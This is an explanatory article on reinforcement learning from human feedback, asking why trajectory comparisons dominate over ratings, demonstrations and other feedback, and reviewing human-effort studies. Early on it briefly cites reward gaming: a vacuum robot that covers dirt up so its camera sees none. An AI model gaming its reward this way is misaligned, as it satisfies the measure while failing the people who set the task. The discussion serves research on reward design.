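# Why reinforcement learning from human feedback relies mostly on comparing trajectories

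## What trajectory comparisons are and how far they dominate

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what it does, and learns by trial and error to collect more of them. Normally an engineer writes the rule that sets the rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's judgements of the agent's behaviour replace that rule. The most common judgement is a comparison, in which a person watches two recordings of the agent and picks the better one. A program then infers from many such choices what to reward. Engineers have trained simulated robots, game-playing agents and language models this way.

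People could also teach an agent by grading each recording, performing the task themselves, correcting its mistakes, or saying in words what they want. Comparison may have become more common because people find it easy, because it suits the mathematics, or because an influential 2017 experiment used it with cheap simulated labellers and later researchers kept the set-up. If habit is the main reason, there may be better kinds of feedback that few people have tried properly.

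### A backflip and its missing reward

A simulated one-legged robot, for example, might have to learn a backflip. At each moment it is in a state, which consists of its joint angles, speed and body height. It takes an action by driving each motor with a certain force, and the simulated physics puts it in a new state. The robot's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes that policy. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the flip, from standing still to landing or falling over. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory, often shown to people as a clip of a second or two.

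A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The return of a trajectory τ adds these numbers up:

R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of rewards. The same sum over a segment is the segment's partial return. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so the policy it seeks depends on r.

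It is hard to choose r for a backflip. An engineer might reward backward rotation, and the robot might then fall over and roll along the floor. Rewarding height as well could produce a robot that leaps, turns and lands on its head, because the reward doesn't include the landing. Rewarding only a complete flip avoids both problems, but an untrained robot then has almost nothing to learn from, since random movements hardly ever produce a flip. Each added term also needs a weight, so someone has to decide how much rotation is worth how much height.

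Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, sort such problems into four kinds. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the task, like a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt and therefore covers the dirt up. Second, the reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these two purposes conflict. Third, combining several objectives may require weights that nobody knows. Fourth, some outcomes seem to call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to make up a finite one. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this last problem with a study of medical treatment that set the reward for the patient's death at −60. It is hard to see why −60 would be a better choice than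 −600.

Someone who cannot write a reward function for a backflip can usually still tell a good backflip from a bad one. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) starts from this observation. Its example is swarm robotics, where an expert can hardly design a reward function or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do.

### The training loop

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a generic algorithm that alternates between learning a reward and doing ordinary reinforcement learning. For the backflip, it works as follows.

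1. The agent acts. Its first policy is more or less random, so the robot twitches and topples, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments out of the store and puts two of them side by side. Each pair is a query. Some programs draw the pairs at random. Others train several reward models at once and show the pairs on which those models disagree most.
3. A person watches both clips and picks the one that looks more like a backflip. Early on neither does, and the choice may be between falling forwards and falling backwards.
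4. The program fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the choices so far. The network outputs a number for each state and action. The program adds up these numbers over each clip and adjusts the network until the clips that people preferred tend to have the higher totals.
5. The agent trains with a standard algorithm, using the reward model's output as its reward. The improved policy yields new trajectories, from which the program draws new queries.

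The fourth step usually links totals to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one clip to the other is a logistic function of the difference between their totals. In the third step, many interfaces also let the person say that the clips are equally good or that they can't be compared. The program treats the first answer as an even chance of preferring either clip, and drops the query after the second. Some researchers leave out the "equally good" option because they consider true ties rare.

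Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a human could in principle give every reward directly, but the agent would then have to wait for each one, and the human would have to keep producing consistent numbers for as long as training lasted. A reward model instead learns from people's judgements of a small part of the agent's behaviour and scores the rest, so a robot can practise overnight using answers that somebody gave in the afternoon.

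This arrangement has two drawbacks. First, most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward, but here the reward changes while the agent is learning from it, because each batch of answers alters the reward model. Second, the program fits the model to predict choices between clips but then uses it to train a policy, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way can fall short of the best one.

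Some methods don't use a reward model. Wirth and colleagues distinguish algorithms that adjust the policy directly to agree with the comparisons, algorithms that learn to predict which of two actions a person would prefer, and algorithms that learn a numerical score, as in the loop above. Learning a score became the dominant approach. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, hardly anyone adjusted the policy directly for a long time, until the method returned in language model fine-tuning.

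### Other things a person could do

Almost any other form of teaching could replace the step in which a person picks a clip. The table lists the main options, using the backflip as the example for each.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the judgement covers | On the backflip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives a grade, or marks behaviour as good or bad | One action, segment or trajectory on its own | "Six out of ten" for one attempt |
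| Demonstration | Performs the task | The person's own performance, which serves as the model to follow | Steers the robot through a flip with a controller |
| Correction | Improves a behaviour after seeing it | The agent's version against the improved one | Redraws the path of the leg so that it tucks earlier |
| Intervention | Stops the agent or takes over while it is acting | The moment at which things were going wrong | Grabs the controls as the robot tips sideways |
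| Language | Comments, instructs or states a rule | Anything from one action to the whole task | "Tuck the leg sooner" |
| Comparison of actions | Picks the better of two actions in the same state | Two possible next moves | From this crouch, push off now or sink lower |
| Comparison of states | Picks the better of two situations | Two moments, whatever led to them | Upside down in mid-air, or flat on the floor |
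| Comparison of trajectories | Picks the better of two recordings | Two stretches of behaviour, with their results | The left clip or the right clip |

A person only needs to watch to give ratings or comparisons, but needs some skill at the task to give demonstrations or corrections. Intervening also requires good timing.

The last three rows look alike, but each requires a person to answer quite a different question. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate this with chess, where annotators mark moves from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move and use separate symbols for how good a position is. The two marks can disagree. A brilliant move may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat and still lead to a poor position, while a player who misses a forced win with a weak move may still be comfortably ahead. Likewise, when the robot is in a hopeless tumble, throwing out its leg may be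 the best action available even though the state stays bad.

To compare two actions fairly, a person has to know what would follow from each. Wirth and colleagues consider this demanding, and comparing states only slightly less so, because a state's value also depends partly on what can follow from it. When comparing trajectories, the person can see the outcome. But the algorithm is told only which trajectory was better, and has to work out which of its many actions made it so, which is called the credit assignment problem. The two trajectories also have to be comparable. If one robot starts upright and the other starts on its back, the person may be judging the starting position rather than the policy. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle trajectories from different starting states.

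The same survey calls trajectory preferences the most general type, meaning that the other types can be expressed as preferences between trajectories. A preference between two actions in state s is a preference between two one-step trajectories, (s, a₁) and (s, a₂). A preference for one state over another means that the best action from the first is preferred to every action from the second, which is a set of one-step comparisons. Feedback that is not a comparison can often be converted into one. Ratings of seven and five imply that the first attempt was better than the second, although the ratings cannot be recovered from that preference. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz from 2013, observes that a demonstration implies that the person prefers it to everything else the robot might have done. An algorithm built for comparisons can therefore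 use much other feedback after conversion. This generality is not evidence that comparisons are the best feedback to ask people for, and the conversion loses information, since a nine against a two becomes the same single preference as a seven against a six.

### Origins in 2011 and 2012

Comparisons came late to the field. In the 2000s, researchers had people reward an agent directly, advise it on what to do, or criticise what it had done. Kaufmann and colleagues date the modern method to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which comparisons replace numerical rewards in setting the goal.

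In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), Akrour and colleagues wanted robots to learn without a simulator. The robot gives a complete demonstration of a candidate policy, and the expert ranks that policy against those from earlier rounds. The program learns from the rankings to estimate how good a policy is, then uses the estimate to build new candidates. The process repeats until the expert has the behaviour she wants. *APRIL*, the following year, added a way to choose the next demonstration so that each answer would be more informative. In a poster, *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag described comparison as less demanding than writing a reward function or providing target trajectories, because it needs only a few bits of information from the expert.

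The other paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng et al., 2011), used a different unit of comparison. Fürnkranz and colleagues, an overlapping team, published the full version in 2012. The program takes a state, tries each available action in turn, and follows the current policy from there. If the trajectory that began with action a turns out better than the one that began with action b, the program records that a beats b in that state. From many such records, it learns to rank actions in states it has not met. Wirth and colleagues classify the method under action preferences because each comparison of trajectories produces a preference between two actions. In this first implementation, the program derived the preferences from utilities it had observed for the trajectories, without human comparisons.

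Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, showed the expert pairs of trajectories that began in the same state and were typically much shorter than the whole task. They assumed that the expert prefers the trajectory closer to what an ideal policy would have done. Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over policies and updates it with every answer. Here too the expert was simulated; Wirth and Fürnkranz note that the experiments computed the feedback from explicit knowledge of the ideal policy.

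Short clips and computed answers are both about as old as the field. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) presents the use of short clips as an advance made by the 2017 experiment. They were an advance over Akrour's full demonstrations, because a clip takes less effort to judge, but Wilson and colleagues had already shortened their trajectories five years before the experiment.

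### How common comparisons are

Wirth and colleagues call trajectory preferences both the most general type and the most widely used. Of the fifteen algorithms or families of related algorithms in their summary table, eleven use trajectory preferences, three use state preferences, and one, the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, uses action preferences. Abdelkareem and colleagues, who cover later work, also call trajectory preferences the most common type and say that most of the methods they review rely on them.

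Both statements compare trajectory preferences only with state and action preferences, within a literature defined by learning from preferences. The count of eleven out of fifteen therefore doesn't show whether researchers use comparisons more often than ratings or demonstrations.

Kaufmann and colleagues cover more kinds of feedback, including ratings, improvements, natural language and several rarer kinds alongside comparisons, and they word their claims more cautiously. They write that binary comparisons and rankings are "among the most common types", and that learning a reward model from comparisons of two trajectories is probably the most studied scenario. They give no figures for either claim. They concentrate on work in which a reward model, learned interactively from human feedback, is the only source of information about the goal. This excludes learning from demonstrations alone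 and human hints to an agent that already has a reward.

The way people use the term RLHF also suggests that comparisons dominate. Kaufmann and colleagues count ten kinds of feedback under RLHF, only four of which are comparisons or rankings of trajectories, states or actions, but in practice many people mean only those four. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) report in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that pairwise preferences have become so widespread that RLHF is often used as a synonym for reinforcement learning from human preferences. They consider a choice between two outputs a very limited way for a person to communicate, and they want a broader range of feedback.

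Their survey also provides the best evidence that comparisons don't dominate everywhere. Metz and colleagues classified 141 papers on human feedback to agents, and the appendix briefly describes the feedback in each. By a rough tally, 23 of the 141 descriptions (about one in six) mention preferences or rankings. Some of those concern actions, states or household objects rather than trajectories, so the share for trajectory comparisons is smaller still. The other descriptions include action advice, scalar feedback, demonstrations, physical corrections to a robot arm, spoken commands, facial expressions, gaze and error signals from the brain.

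The tally overstates the variety of feedback because a few works fill several rows, one for each kind they tried. The search terms are a bigger problem. Metz and colleagues looked for phrases such as "interactive reinforcement learning", "human-agent interaction" and "agent machine teaching", and none of their five search phrases contains the word "preference". This search will find many papers from robotics and human-computer interaction but may well miss papers described as preference learning. The tally also gives a small robot study the same weight as a widely adopted method. Neither one in six nor eleven in fifteen is an estimate of how often researchers in general use comparisons. The two figures differ so much mainly because the surveyors looked for different things.

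The two literatures use feedback for different purposes. In much of the work on advice, the agent already has a reward from its environment, and the human helps it learn faster or explore better. Metz and colleagues note that corrections generally come in combination with other feedback, while preferences have served as the only source for training a reward model. Comparisons clearly lead in this second role. For example, a robot that already earns reward for flipping can use a hint to tuck its leg sooner, but if it has no reward, people must first define what counts as a backflip, and researchers mostly have them do so by showing them two clips and asking which is better.

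## The case from human effort: is comparing easier than rating, advising or demonstrating?

Researchers usually defend trajectory comparisons as the easiest feedback for a person to give. Wirth and colleagues call them "arguably the least demanding" type of preference for the expert and attribute the method's popularity to this. Designers want to keep the person's task simple, so they leave the hard part, credit assignment, to the algorithm. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) similarly argue that comparing requires little thought, expertise or training, and that people's answers tend to vary less than scores would, because nobody has to fix an absolute scale.

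This defence holds that comparing finished trajectories is easier than each alternative for a different reason. Advising an action, like choosing between two actions, requires a person to predict what will follow, whereas a finished trajectory already shows it. Advice can also be ambiguous. "Push off" may mean that the action looks good now or that it leads to the best final result. Wirth and colleagues point out that judgements of the first kind are hard to use, because an algorithm cannot weigh momentary advantages in different states against each other. Demonstrating requires skill at the task, and a person rating clips must keep to the same scale throughout.

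The argument about foresight is weaker than it looks. Wirth and colleagues make it for full trajectories, but researchers often show people clips of a second or two. If a clip ends with the robot upside down in mid-air, the viewer has to guess how it will land, much as an adviser would. People also seem to like some of the supposedly harder kinds of teaching. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites studies in which people enjoyed showing an agent what to do, and others in which they found action advice less frustrating because the agent acted on it at once. But people may enjoy demonstrating a task even if they find it hard to do well. Most of the measurements concern ratings, where the argument is about scales.

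### Why scores drift

The meaning of a six out of ten depends on what the rater considers a five and a seven, and people differ on this. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), university students graded machine translations from one to five. The students agreed with one another more after the researchers adjusted each student's grades to the same average and spread, so some students had apparently favoured one part of the scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people chose how many grades to use for clips of simulated robots, and their choices ranged from four to twelve.

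A single person's rating scale also changes over time. Kharyal and colleagues borrow the term "response shift" from medical research, where it describes patients who change their internal standards between one questionnaire and the next. They expect the same of someone who watches a robot improve. Early on, the person would distinguish several grades of failure, but later would rate them all as equally bad.

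Even two items may be enough to produce such an effect. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants critiqued a robot made to look cute and a normal one. On average, they rated the normal robot's cuteness 3.14 when it came first and 2.43 when it came second. They rated the cute robot 3.71 when it came first and 4.29 when it came second. The researchers suspect that people used the earlier robot as a baseline, which would make their ratings partly comparisons. The scores varied widely within each group, so this evidence is weak.

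The evidence is firmer that people adjust their feedback to what the learner can already do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each worker learned beforehand whether the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". The bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog took a detour around them, and the good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled from an electric shock to treats.

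For two rounds each dog behaved as the worker had been led to expect. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers looked at the feedback on the first step of that detour. Workers gave the step +9.8 on average if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The step was identical in all three groups, but it was an improvement for the bad dog, no improvement for the alright dog and a lapse for the good dog.

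These numbers cause problems for an algorithm that treats them as the fixed value of an action. TAMER, an earlier framework by Knox and Stone, treats each piece of human feedback as a sample of the reward for the latest state and action. It fits a reward function to these samples, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. If a dog learned this way and its trainer stopped praising it for sitting because it had already learned to sit, it may unlearn sitting.

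MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that reads the feedback differently, as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is its expected return if it follows that policy from s onward. When the agent adopts a good action, V rises to equal Q and the advantage falls to zero, just as a trainer's praise tapers off. A mediocre action has a positive advantage under a bad policy and a negative one under a good policy. Shifting feedback is therefore a problem only for algorithms that assume a fixed scale, and MacGlashan and colleagues regard it as a sensible way to teach. The workers gave their feedback live, one step at a time, so applying the result to people who grade recordings requires some extrapolation.

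An invented example shows how drift could distort the scores given to recorded backflips. Suppose a rater starts from 5 and adds the difference between a clip's true quality and the average quality of recent clips. In the first hour the robot mostly collapses, and the average quality is 1. A half-turn that ends on the robot's back has quality 3, so it gets 5 + (3 − 1) = 7. By the fourth hour most attempts are clean flips, and the average is 7. A full flip with a stumble on landing has quality 6, so it gets 5 + (6 − 7) = 4. The half-turn therefore has a higher score than the full flip, even though its quality is lower.

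If the rater had watched these two clips side by side, the same standard b would have applied to both, and the full flip would have scored higher by (5 + 6 − b) − (5 + 3 − b) = 3, whatever b was. Adjusting the scores for the rater's average and spread over the whole session, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, would not correct them, because it keeps the two clips in the same order.

Designers can limit drift in scores by showing users clips they have already scored. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows each new clip beside four earlier ones. Two have predicted returns close to the new clip's, and the other two follow a similar path. The user can revise the old scores or skip a difficult clip. In a small trial, about three hundred scores were enough to train a simulated robot arm to press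 a button. The user keeps the scale steady by comparing clips, so the objections to scoring clips in isolation don't apply to scoring them with reference clips.

### The psychology of relative judgement

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the idea of relative judgement a mathematical form in 1927. His law of comparative judgement assumes that a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next around some average. Bewley and Lecue use the law as their preference model. The probability that a person prefers clip i to clip j is

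P(i ≻ j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2σᵢⱼ) )

where μᵢ and μⱼ are the average impressions, σᵢ² and σⱼ² are their variances, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The covariance σᵢⱼ measures how far the two impressions err together.

The covariance term gives one reason why seeing both clips at once might help. Suppose that clip i is better by 1 and that both variances are 1. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is 2 and the person picks the better clip with probability Φ(0.71), or about 76%. Now suppose that a bad mood or an awkward camera angle affects both impressions alike, giving the errors a covariance of 0.8. The variance of the difference falls to 0.4 and the probability rises to Φ(1.58), or about 94%. Errors are probably closer to the correlated case when a person views the clips side by side, and closer to the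 independent case when they score them an hour apart. Experiments would have to measure how strongly real labellers' errors correlate.

George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* reviews experiments on absolute judgement. In some of them, people heard a single tone and had to say which of several pitches it was. People could reliably identify only about seven levels along one dimension, although they could hear far smaller differences between two tones played in succession. If the same limit holds for rating clips of robots, a scale from 0 to 100 has many more levels than a rater can use.

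In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had one member of their team rate a simulated running robot on scales of two to eight grades. Scales of three to seven grades produced better-trained robots than scales of two or eight. This fits Miller's limit but gives it little support, because the experiment used only one rater and three runs per scale.

Yannakakis and Martínez took the argument further in *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a paper on emotion questionnaires. They recommended asking for rankings instead of ratings, because people interpret the points of a scale differently and researchers then average the points as though they were evenly spaced. The step from "bad" to "neutral" may be much larger than the step from "neutral" to "good". The 2017 experimenters also reported the impression that people found comparisons easier to give than scores in some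 domains.

### Speed and error

"Easier" can mean that people answer faster, agree more with each other, repeat their own answers more reliably, or feel less strain. These don't always go together, and many people who call a task easier don't specify which they mean.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured speed and error in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. Each worker was randomly assigned either to enter a number for every item or to view the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger value. To compare the two groups' errors, the researchers converted consecutive numerical answers into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error. For advertising taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted how often workers disagreed.

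They reported the median time for the whole task, and comparing was faster in all seven experiments. But a worker gives only five answers when comparing ten items in pairs, and ten when scoring them. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), which reuses the data, are consistent with this. Once the scores had been converted to comparisons, the tagline experiment yielded 500 comparisons from 100 people, or five each. The last column of the table divides the reported times by the number of answers.

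| Task | Error, comparing / scoring | Whole task, comparing / scoring | Per answer, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of taglines | 29% / 31% | 251 s / 342 s | 50 s / 34 s |
| Area of circles | 6% / 18% | 98 s / 181 s | 8 s / 7 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% / 46% | 144 s / 525 s | 36 s / 66 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% / 17% | 31 s / 70 s | 6 s / 7 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% / 46% | 84 s / 305 s | 11 s / 19 s |
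| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 66 s / 134 s | 13 s / 13 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% / 27% | 105 s / 185 s | 11 s / 9 s |

Comparing was clearly faster per answer than scoring for spelling mistakes and distances, where a scorer has to count or estimate a quantity. It was slower for taglines, and the other four tasks showed little difference. Comparing produced fewer errors in every task, but some of the smallest gaps were for taglines and search results, the two tasks that depend on opinion and so are the closest to judging a backflip. People who compare are evidently not scoring each item privately and subtracting the scores.

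Comparisons can contain fewer errors per answer and still give a worse final estimate, because each one yields only one bit. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise makes up for this. With n answers about d items, the best method of estimating the items' qualities from scores has a worst-case average squared error of dσ_c²/n, where σ_c² is the variance of the scoring noise. For comparisons with noise variance σ_o², they could prove only that the error lies between 0.0008κ and 5/κ² times dσ_o²/n. Here κ is always below 1/4 and shrinks as the items' qualities spread out relative to the noise.

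The upper bound is therefore more than 80 times dσ_o²/n, so comparing is sure to beat scoring only if its noise variance is less than an eightieth of scoring's. The real threshold may be far more favourable to comparing, but the bounds are too loose to locate it. A follow-up, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), again concludes that the choice depends on the noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or answers. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

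They followed it on three tasks, drawing five workers from each group a hundred times and estimating the true values from their answers. For distances, estimates from comparisons had about half the squared error of estimates from scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, the errors were similar (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

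White and colleagues ran the test that most resembles the training loop for robots. Twenty non-experts taught a simulated swimmer, a running robot or a one-legged robot learning to backflip. Each person spent half an hour rating clips of one to two seconds and half an hour comparing pairs of such clips, in random order. They gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, so a comparison took about 60% longer. For the running robot it took more than twice as long, mainly because the two clips often looked nearly the same.

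People made fewer comparisons than ratings in half an hour, but each comparison covers two clips, so they judged about 520 clips by comparing and 420 by rating. The rating scale also had only two grades, good and bad. The result therefore shows that rating one clip as good or bad is faster than choosing between two, but not how long people would need to grade a clip out of ten.

How long a comparison takes depends heavily on what people compare. In the user study in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), participants took 2.8 seconds on average to choose between two candidate solutions to a decision problem. White's participants took about seven seconds to compare two very short clips.

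### Agreement with other people and with oneself

Fast answers are of little use if they are inconsistent. Kreutzer and colleagues tested how well different people agreed with each other and how well each person agreed with their own earlier answers. Sixteen students graded single translations on the five-point scale, and fourteen others chose between two translations or declared no preference. Both tasks used the same 400 pairs of translations, and a quarter of the pairs appeared twice. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

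Agreement between raters was similarly poor for both methods, at 0.23 for grades and 0.24 for comparisons. Adjusting for each student's average and spread raised the figure for grades to 0.28. Comparisons have no equivalent adjustment, so individual habits stay in the data. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only the more self-consistent students, eight of the sixteen graders and five of the fourteen comparers, agreement reached 0.51 for grades and 0.39 for comparisons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites these figures when it calls five-point ratings more reliable. When the researchers instead removed the translations that people disagreed about most, comparisons came out slightly ahead, at 0.35 against 0.32, so the ranking of the methods depends on which data are excluded.

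Students were more self-consistent when comparing, with an average alpha of 0.51 against 0.40. The researchers suggest that a second translation gives people more cues to judge by. But with so few students, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Students who compared may therefore have agreed more with their own earlier answers but no more with each other, which can easily happen if each person has a firm but personal idea of which errors matter.

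*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu et al., 2023) tested whether finer scales make people less consistent. One group of crowdworkers marked a robot's behaviour as positive or negative, and another gave it a number. People who gave numbers repeated their answers less exactly, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed small mismatches, such as a seven followed by an eight, which reflect little change of opinion. The experiment didn't include trajectory comparisons, so it weakens one objection to scores but doesn't show that scores are better than comparisons.

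### How hard people find it

Reported effort doesn't consistently favor one method either. The students in Kreutzer's experiment rated the difficulty of their task from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Comparing averaged 5.69 and grading 4.8. Students who graded had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while those who compared struggled with translations that were similar or similarly bad. But White's participants found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, though they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparing because it was more of a challenge.

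The two results are compatible. To grade a long sentence from one to five, a rater has to decide how much a mistranslated verb matters, and seeing a second translation helps with that. Rating a two-second clip as good or bad requires no such decision, so a second clip only adds viewing time.

Adding detail to a comparison also takes effort. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users either chose between two trajectories or moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one, and they found the plain choice slightly easier. Giving numbers can be harder outside comparisons too. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), eleven people gave feedback on how a robot arm touched them, either by description or by setting magnitudes. Ten preferred to describe, and they reported less mental strain when they did.

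Ratings needn't be tiring, though. The eight participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues gave 100 ratings each for one or both of two simulated robots, and put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody in the study compared clips, so the result shows that rating was comfortable but not whether it was easier than comparing.

The worst result for comparisons comes from a study of people with severe physical impairments. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave around them, for example how fast it should move and how close it should come. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and spoken or written comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The comparison method required 153 choices, but participants had made only about 41 when the researchers stopped the session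 at thirty minutes. They also reported a much heavier workload than with comments, and one person's fatigue from comparing spoiled the next task.

At 44 seconds a choice, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Much of that time comes from the design, which compared every configuration with every other. A program that chose its queries well would need fewer, though Shankar and colleagues doubt it would need few enough. The questionnaire also let people set the robot's speed directly, which works for a few adjustable settings but not for a backflip.

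Ease therefore explains less of why comparisons dominate than their defenders suggest. Comparing reduces errors and spares people from inventing numbers, but giving a simple verdict on a short clip can be quicker and more pleasant. The argument that people's rating scales drift is stronger in principle, and drift should matter most in long sessions with an improving agent. White's participants taught robots that were learning throughout the half hour, and their ratings still trained the robots about as well as their comparisons did, or better. This was a mild test of drift because it lasted only half an hour and used two grades, but the argument depends on tests of this kind.

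### Where comparing becomes hard

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, examined how people compare robot trajectories. In a preliminary study, twelve people watched pairs of videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. They judged 36 pairs in about fifteen minutes, then watched a recording of their session and explained their choices.

Eight of the twelve participants knew too little about the robot to settle on criteria that would cover new situations. One participant first marked the robot down for knocking a can over because he assumed it could not then pick the can up. After seeing it push a can down and grab it anyway, he changed how much collisions mattered to him. This is also a form of drift. Comparing removes the shifting scale, but people can still change what they are looking for, and the program cannot distinguish answers given before the change from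 those given after. Bewley and Lecue's claim that comparing takes little expertise is true in that anyone can press a button, but knowing what to look for takes longer.

The participants also missed details, such as a small collision between the can and the table. Some became bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

Lyu and colleagues then designed FARPLS, an interface meant to fix these problems. It marks key moments in each video, such as collisions, and lets the user replay them. It displays a chart when a trajectory is unusual, for instance in its path length. It starts with pairs that differ widely so that people can form their criteria early. It also occasionally repeats a pair, then praises the user if the two answers match or suggests a rest if they don't.

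Forty-two new participants each labelled 115 pairs, ten of which were repeats. Half used FARPLS and half used an ordinary interface with two videos and a progress bar. FARPLS users gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs, compared with 79% for users of the ordinary interface. They also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds against 1,350, or roughly 16 seconds a pair against 12. Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups, and FARPLS users were less bored.

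With the ordinary interface, people changed about one in five answers when they saw the same pair again, which is a lot for a supposedly easy judgement, although some of the pairs may have been close. The improvement with FARPLS is harder to interpret because several aids changed at once, and the experiment can't show which of them helped. A chart that highlights an unusual path length may also lead people to judge by path length every time. Their answers would then be more consistent but no closer to what they want from the robot. Lyu and colleagues had too little data to train a reward model and test this.

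People's confidence did not reliably reflect what they had noticed. Users of the ordinary interface rated their confidence at 4.81 out of 7, which was not significantly different from the FARPLS group's rating. Yet in interviews, 18 of the 21 said they had not considered the robot's power use, 14 had neglected contact force, and 8 had neglected the can's orientation. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But power use and contact force can't be seen in a video, and some participants in the preliminary study didn't care about such engineering measures. The neglect of orientation is more worrying because the orientation was visible on screen.

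Longer clips are harder to remember and take more patience to watch. The robot videos in FARPLS lasted up to eight seconds, and by the end of one a viewer may have forgotten how the other began. In *Improving through Interaction* (2026), where people ranked trajectories by preference, the researchers included only three in each query because working memory is limited. A pilot study showed that participants also needed a way to look back at trajectories from earlier queries, so the researchers added a box that kept one in view. Short clips avoid the memory problem but don't show the outcome, so a designer has to balance how much viewers can remember against how much of the outcome they can foresee.

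The problem of different starting positions is easy to miss. The cans in the FARPLS videos lay in random positions, and a robot that had to reach across the table would need a longer path than one with a can right in front of it. A viewer who prefers the shorter path may therefore be rewarding the robot for where its can happened to lie. Randomly cut clips have the same problem, because one backflip clip may start at take-off and the other halfway through a fall.

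### "Equal" and "cannot compare"

An interface that forces a choice turns these difficulties into noise. The "equal" and "cannot compare" buttons avoid this. A person presses "equal" when they judge that neither clip is better, and "cannot compare" when they have no judgement to give, perhaps because one clip is better in one way and worse in another.

Ties are common when the clips are alike. In a blinded study in *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared clips of successful robot movements produced by two methods, using a scale from −100 to 100 with 0 for no preference. The newer method won 69.68% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those that were not ties. If the first percentage counts ties as non-wins, about 13% of the answers were ties, and an interface without an "equal" button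 would have forced a choice on those pairs.

A tie pushes the reward model to give both clips the same total reward, but it doesn't record whether both were good or both were terrible. Kreutzer and colleagues noticed the same problem with translations.

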